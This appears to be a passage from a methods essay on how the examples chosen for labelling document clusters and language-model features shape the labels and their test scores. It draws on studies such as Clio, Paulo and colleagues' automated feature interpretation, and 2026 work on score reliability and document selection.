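Researchers have used tests on held-out documents, which the labeller hasn't seen, much more often. In Johnson and colleagues' study, such a test exposed wrong descriptions of slices that looked coherent. But the held-out documents must come from the whole group. Suppose the reader of the hospital cluster tested "hospital funding" on ten more articles from the top 100, of which 90 are about funding. There would be a 29% chance that all ten fit the label, and she would usually find only one or two that didn't. If she tested ten random articles from the rest of the cluster instead,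 the chance that all ten fit would be less than one in 3,000.

A label's score also depends on which outsiders it is tested on. Korznikov and colleagues tested descriptions on equal numbers of texts that did and didn't activate a feature. In a similar test with 50 articles from the hospital cluster and 50 from the rest of the corpus, "hospital funding" would be right for 45% of the members and 99% of the outsiders. It would score 72% overall despite being wrong about more than half the cluster. A label that is too broad, such as "medical care", could score even higher, since few random outsiders would match it. Outsiders from neighbouring clusters would make the test harder, and separate scores for members and outsiders would show whether the label misses members or matches outsiders.

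It also helps to test a label on a second corpus if the analyst plans to use it there, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. For a news cluster, this could mean articles from another year or publisher. A label that fails this test may still be right for the original articles, but it doesn't generalize to the second corpus.

An analyst can counter positive testing by searching for counterexamples, for instance by looking in a cluster for documents that lack the words in her label. Software can help by proposing criticisms. It may also be better to have someone else do the search. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses, as in Wason's task. This supports having one person write the label and another try to disprove it, though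 the students were not working with documents.

A good way to find counterexamples is to write down a rival label and look for documents that fit only one of the two. "Hospital funding" and "running hospitals" both fit every article in the top ten, but only the second fits an article about night shifts. One such article shows that the narrower label leaves something out, but not how much. Nearly every label for a large group has some exceptions. "Running hospitals" has 100 counterexamples in the cluster and is still a good label for most purposes.

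Control sets have the most direct experimental support. Random sentences showed how often the BERT annotators saw patterns by chance, and random directions showed how often ranking alone produced patterns. Eklund and colleagues' random cluster served a similar purpose.

An analyst could adapt both controls with little extra work. She would add two kinds of set to the clusters to be labelled, some of random articles and some of a random article and its nearest neighbours, without telling the labellers which were which. If they named the random sets with confidence, she would know that they saw themes too readily. If they named the sets of neighbours as easily as the real clusters, she would know that coherent examples were not evidence of a distinct group. She still would not know which of her labels were wrong, so she would have to test each important label on documents from across its cluster.

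## Does the choice matter when a language model reads the examples?

An analyst can test a few important labels by hand, but some projects have thousands of clusters or millions of features to label. Many researchers now have a language model read some members of each group and write a label. In many pipelines, a second model then uses the label to judge which new items belong to the group. Software has to choose the examples for both steps.

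### Labelling clusters of conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to learn what people use its assistant, Claude, for without staff having to read the conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the user's request, and leaves out private details. Software embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, often into thousands of clusters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then receives a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description of what they have in common. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

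The choice of conversations affects these labels before any clustering. Tamkin and colleagues either drew conversations at random or drew Claude's replies at random and kept one per conversation. The second method favours long conversations. Suppose 900 people ask for a photo caption and get one reply each, while 100 people work on a novel and get 20 replies each. The novels make up 10% of the conversations but 69% of the replies, so they would dominate a small sample of replies. The two methods could therefore lead to different labels for the same users. The researchers sampled conversations for their general usage figures and replies for their comparison of languages.

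The labelling model also receives only the summaries. In one published example, a user wants a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, and the summary mentions "digital marketing". This makes little difference to the label, but the labelling model can't recover details the summaries leave out. Clio also discards clusters with too few users or conversations, which protects privacy but means analysts won't see very rare uses.

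Most people who use Clio's results can't open the conversations to check a label, because only authorised staff can see examples unless the data is public or artificial. They therefore have to rely on the system's accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

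This is good evidence that the broad sorting works, at least on artificial conversations, which are probably tidier than real ones. It is weaker evidence about individual cluster labels. If Clio had labelled the hospital cluster "hospital funding" and placed it under health, this test would still have counted the staffing articles as correct. In a related test, Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a group for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct, but the group clearly covers more than one subject.

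### Labelling features and testing the labels

A feature's label is easier to test directly, because software can measure whether a new text activates the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that does this for sparse autoencoders. It first runs 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) through a language model and records which ones activate each feature. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a label.

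A scoring model tests the label in several ways. In detection, it reads the label and five passages at a time and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some passages have the wrong tokens marked, and the model decides which markings are correct. A random label scores about 0.51 on either test. For each feature, the researchers used 100 passages that didn't activate it and 100 that did, with ten from each tenth of the activation range, so a label had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones.

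This last choice makes it possible to compare ways of selecting examples. Paulo and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations often used labels written from top-ranked examples and tested them on a small part of the range. Such a test would not show whether a label failed on lower-ranked examples.

### Top-ranked examples or the whole range?

Paulo and colleagues compared three selections of examples on more than 500 features, and the table gives the median scores. The embedding score measures whether the label's embedding is closer to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't.

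| Passages shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole activation range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| A fixed number from each band of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top-ranked only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Top-ranked passages led to labels that scored slightly worse on fuzzing and detection and slightly better on the embedding score. Fuzzing and detection probably deserve more weight, because they match human ratings more closely. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted sample passages, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.59 with detection and only 0.32 with the embedding score.

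Even so, the differences are small compared with the variation among features. Switching from top-ranked passages to bands raised the median score by 4 points in fuzzing and 2 in detection, while scores for the middle half of the features spanned about 20 points under every selection method.

Labels written from top-ranked passages were also more specific, which created a trade-off that the averages don't show. With these labels, the scoring model accepted fewer passages that didn't activate the feature, but missed more that activated it weakly. Labels written from the whole range also lost accuracy on weak activations, but not as much.

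With equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy is the average of the share of members accepted and the share of non-members rejected. Suppose a narrow label accepts 55% of members and rejects 95% of non-members, while a broad label accepts 75% of members and rejects 75% of non-members. Both have an accuracy of 75%. But if an analyst searched a corpus in which 5% of the documents are members, 37% of the documents found with the narrow label would be members, compared with 14% for the broad one. The narrow label would be better for finding clear cases, and the broad one for finding as many members as possible.

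The choice of passages can make a large difference to the label for a single feature. Given top-ranked passages, the labelling model described one feature as the concept of a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling. The second label scored 0.93 in detection, compared with 0.74 for the first.

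For the other feature, the top-ranked passages were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the label the model wrote from them scored 0.89. When it was given passages from the whole range, the model wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The weaker passages had apparently obscured the theme, as documents with only a small share of a topic can.

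### Which non-members should the test include?

A test also needs items from outside the group, which are usually drawn at random. This can make the test too easy. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random non-members have little in common with the members. For example, a feature might respond to the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river. A scoring model given the label "the word 'bank'" would do very well against random passages, because hardly any of them contain the word. It would fail if the non-members included passages about bank loans.

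The hospital cluster has the same problem. The label "medical care for people and animals" fits every member, but it also fits at least 270 of the 19,000 articles in other clusters. These are the articles on hospital funding in the public spending cluster and on veterinary care in the pets cluster. If the label fits no others, a random sample of 50 articles from other clusters has a 49% chance of including none of them. In that case the label would get a perfect score, although it can't separate the cluster from its neighbours.

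Now suppose the 50 outsiders come from the two neighbouring clusters, which contain 1,000 articles between them. About 13 or 14 of the outsiders would match the same label, so it would be wrong on more than a quarter of them.

Paulo and colleagues suggest something similar for features. Each feature has a direction in the network's internal activity, and features with similar directions often respond to related things, so passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested would make difficult non-members. The researchers did not measure how this method affects the scores, but they cite earlier work in which many labels could not distinguish between very similar features.

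Difficult non-members are much rarer in the corpus than in the test, however, so the score doesn't show how often the label would be wrong in ordinary use. Some may also be outside the group only because the algorithm misplaced them. If "hospital funding" matches an article in the public spending cluster, the label describes the article correctly and the error is in the clustering. An analyst who reports separate scores for random and difficult non-members can see both how well the label would do across the corpus and whether it describes what distinguishes the group.

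### Would another draw give the same score?

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how much the scores of feature labels depend on choices in the pipeline. They used sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus (a mixed collection called the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
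- the draw of examples, with five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the labelling model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers used detection, fuzzing and an older test called simulation, in which the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature will respond. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

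$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores for the same feature. It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and close to 0 if the score depends almost entirely on the pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

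| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, drawing new examples changed a feature's score much more than rewording its label or using a different labelling model. A fourth score, which measures whether only texts that fit the label activate the feature strongly, behaved much like simulation. The average over all features was fairly stable under most changes, so a paper that reported only averages would not show how much individual features' scores changed.

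The instability matters when researchers pick the best-labelled features for further work. Two random lists of ten features from a pool of 250 would share 0.4 features on average. On every score except fuzzing, the top-ten lists from two different draws overlapped by about that much or less.

The researchers also compared three types of autoencoder, and the type accounted for less of the variation in scores than the pipeline choices did together. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the type for less than 7%. The type's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Many papers use these scores to claim that one type of autoencoder is easier to interpret than another, but a single draw from a single corpus is weak support for that claim.

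By two automatic measures, the labels for a feature remained very similar across draws, even when their scores changed a lot. Such measures can miss a difference that matters, since "hospital funding" and "hospital staffing" would also look similar. But some of the instability in the scores probably comes from the test itself, because detection used only ten passages that activated the feature and ten that didn't. An accuracy of 75% on 20 passages has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used.

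A low score when the corpus changes isn't always a fault either, because a feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text, as the BERT neurons did. However, van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and general web text, which are fairly similar.

All the examples in the five draws were top-ranked, so the study can't show whether sampling from the whole range would make scores more stable or less stable. It also used a single scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition. Its variance estimates are approximate. Van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for other scoring models or autoencoders.

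Their results affect how far to trust the earlier comparison. The average advantage of sampling from the whole range is fairly reliable because it comes from more than 500 features. The labels for "buffer" and food are less reliable evidence, since another draw of passages might have narrowed either gap.

### Choosing documents before there are any clusters

Selection can also determine which groups an analyst finds. Pipelines that use language models to find themes are often too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so researchers run them on a subset. In *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*, Rangreji, Zhong and Field (April 2026) tested how the choice of subset affects the themes when the researcher has a particular question in mind.

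They used 171,332 biomedical articles on coronaviruses with 15 questions, and 171,216 patient reviews of doctors with 11 questions. For each question, they selected 1,000 documents in seven ways and analysed each selection with LDA, BERTopic, TopicGPT and HiCode. The last two use a language model to find and name the themes. The main score was relevance, the average cosine similarity between the question's embedding and each theme's embedding.

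| How the 1,000 articles on coronaviruses were selected | TopicGPT | BERTopic | LDA | HiCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Keyword search | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Combined search, adjusted for variety | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Combined search with extra keywords | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
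| At random from the combined search's top 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Random selection did worst for every method but HiCode, as one would expect for a narrow question. If 500 of the 171,332 articles deal with a subject, a random sample of 1,000 will include about three on average. BERTopic needed at least five articles to form a cluster in this study, and the sample has an 83% chance of containing fewer. The doctor reviews showed a similar but weaker pattern.

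Random selection produced more varied themes, but the extra variety came mainly from themes unrelated to the question. Among relevant themes, variety was about the same for every selection. With TopicGPT and BERTopic, random articles on coronaviruses led to only 4% to 9% of the relevant themes found from other selections.

With the same two methods, even the better searches, which were based on embeddings, found only 52% to 68% of one another's relevant themes. Rangreji and colleagues take this as a sign that the searches converge, but an analyst who used only one would have missed roughly a third to a half of the relevant themes another found. The exact share depends on how similar two themes must be to count as the same.

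One of the questions was how the pandemic had affected violence in society. Keyword search matched the word "society" to the names of medical societies, so about 300 of its 1,000 articles ended up in themes about medical specialties. Embedding search led to seven relevant themes, including one on violence against health workers that was based on just 13 articles. The combined search led to only eight themes in all, one of which merged domestic violence, mental health and women's issues. TopicGPT produced the themes in every case, so the differences were due to which articles were selected.

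The relevance scores may exaggerate the advantage of searching by embeddings, because Rangreji and colleagues used the same embedding model to select documents and to measure how relevant the themes were. If the model placed a theme close to the question, documents about that theme would be more likely to be selected and the theme would also score higher, whether or not a person would find it relevant. The study also had no complete list of correct themes to check against, covered only health-related text, and always selected 1,000 documents.

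Rangreji and colleagues advise against random sampling for answering a specific question but consider it appropriate for describing a corpus broadly. A search, like a ranked list, can't show how common a theme is in the whole corpus.

### Do these results apply to human readers?

People and language models can produce labels of similar quality. In a study by Paulo and colleagues, a human's labels for 100 features scored 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B's labels. ProxAnn's language-model annotators also did about as well as a single reader in some conditions. This makes it plausible that top-ranked examples would also lead people to write narrower labels, but neither study tested different ways of selecting examples with human labellers.

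A language model can read far more examples than a person can. A random sample of 10 articles from the hospital cluster often includes none about veterinary clinics, but a sample of 50 would include none only 0.5% of the time. A model that could read all 1,000 articles would not need a selection.

Adding more examples of the same kind helps much less. When Paulo and colleagues increased the number of passages from across the range from 10 to 40, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 passages brought no further gain. The model did about as well with 10 of these passages as with 40 top-ranked ones, which also scored 0.73. People may well gain less from extra documents than a model does, because they get tired and may settle on a label early.

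A more capable model might write better labels from the same examples, but the evidence is limited and somewhat dated. Llama 3.1 70B scored 6 points higher in fuzzing than the 8B version, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the 70B version. Even the two 2026 studies used small models such as GPT-4o mini. The newest models may be better at noticing that a set of examples is mixed, but they could not notice veterinary articles that the selection had left out.

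Instructions can also keep a minority out of the label. Paulo and colleagues told the labelling model to be concise and said it needn't mention uninformative examples, and Clio's model is prompted for common themes. A model with such a prompt might leave out five veterinary articles among 50. HiCode's prompts include the researcher's question, and its themes were almost as relevant to that question when the documents were random, which shows how strong the effect of a prompt can be. A person who knows what a study is about may also see that subject in whatever she reads, but if she comes across an odd article she can search for others like it, which a model given a fixed set of examples can't do.
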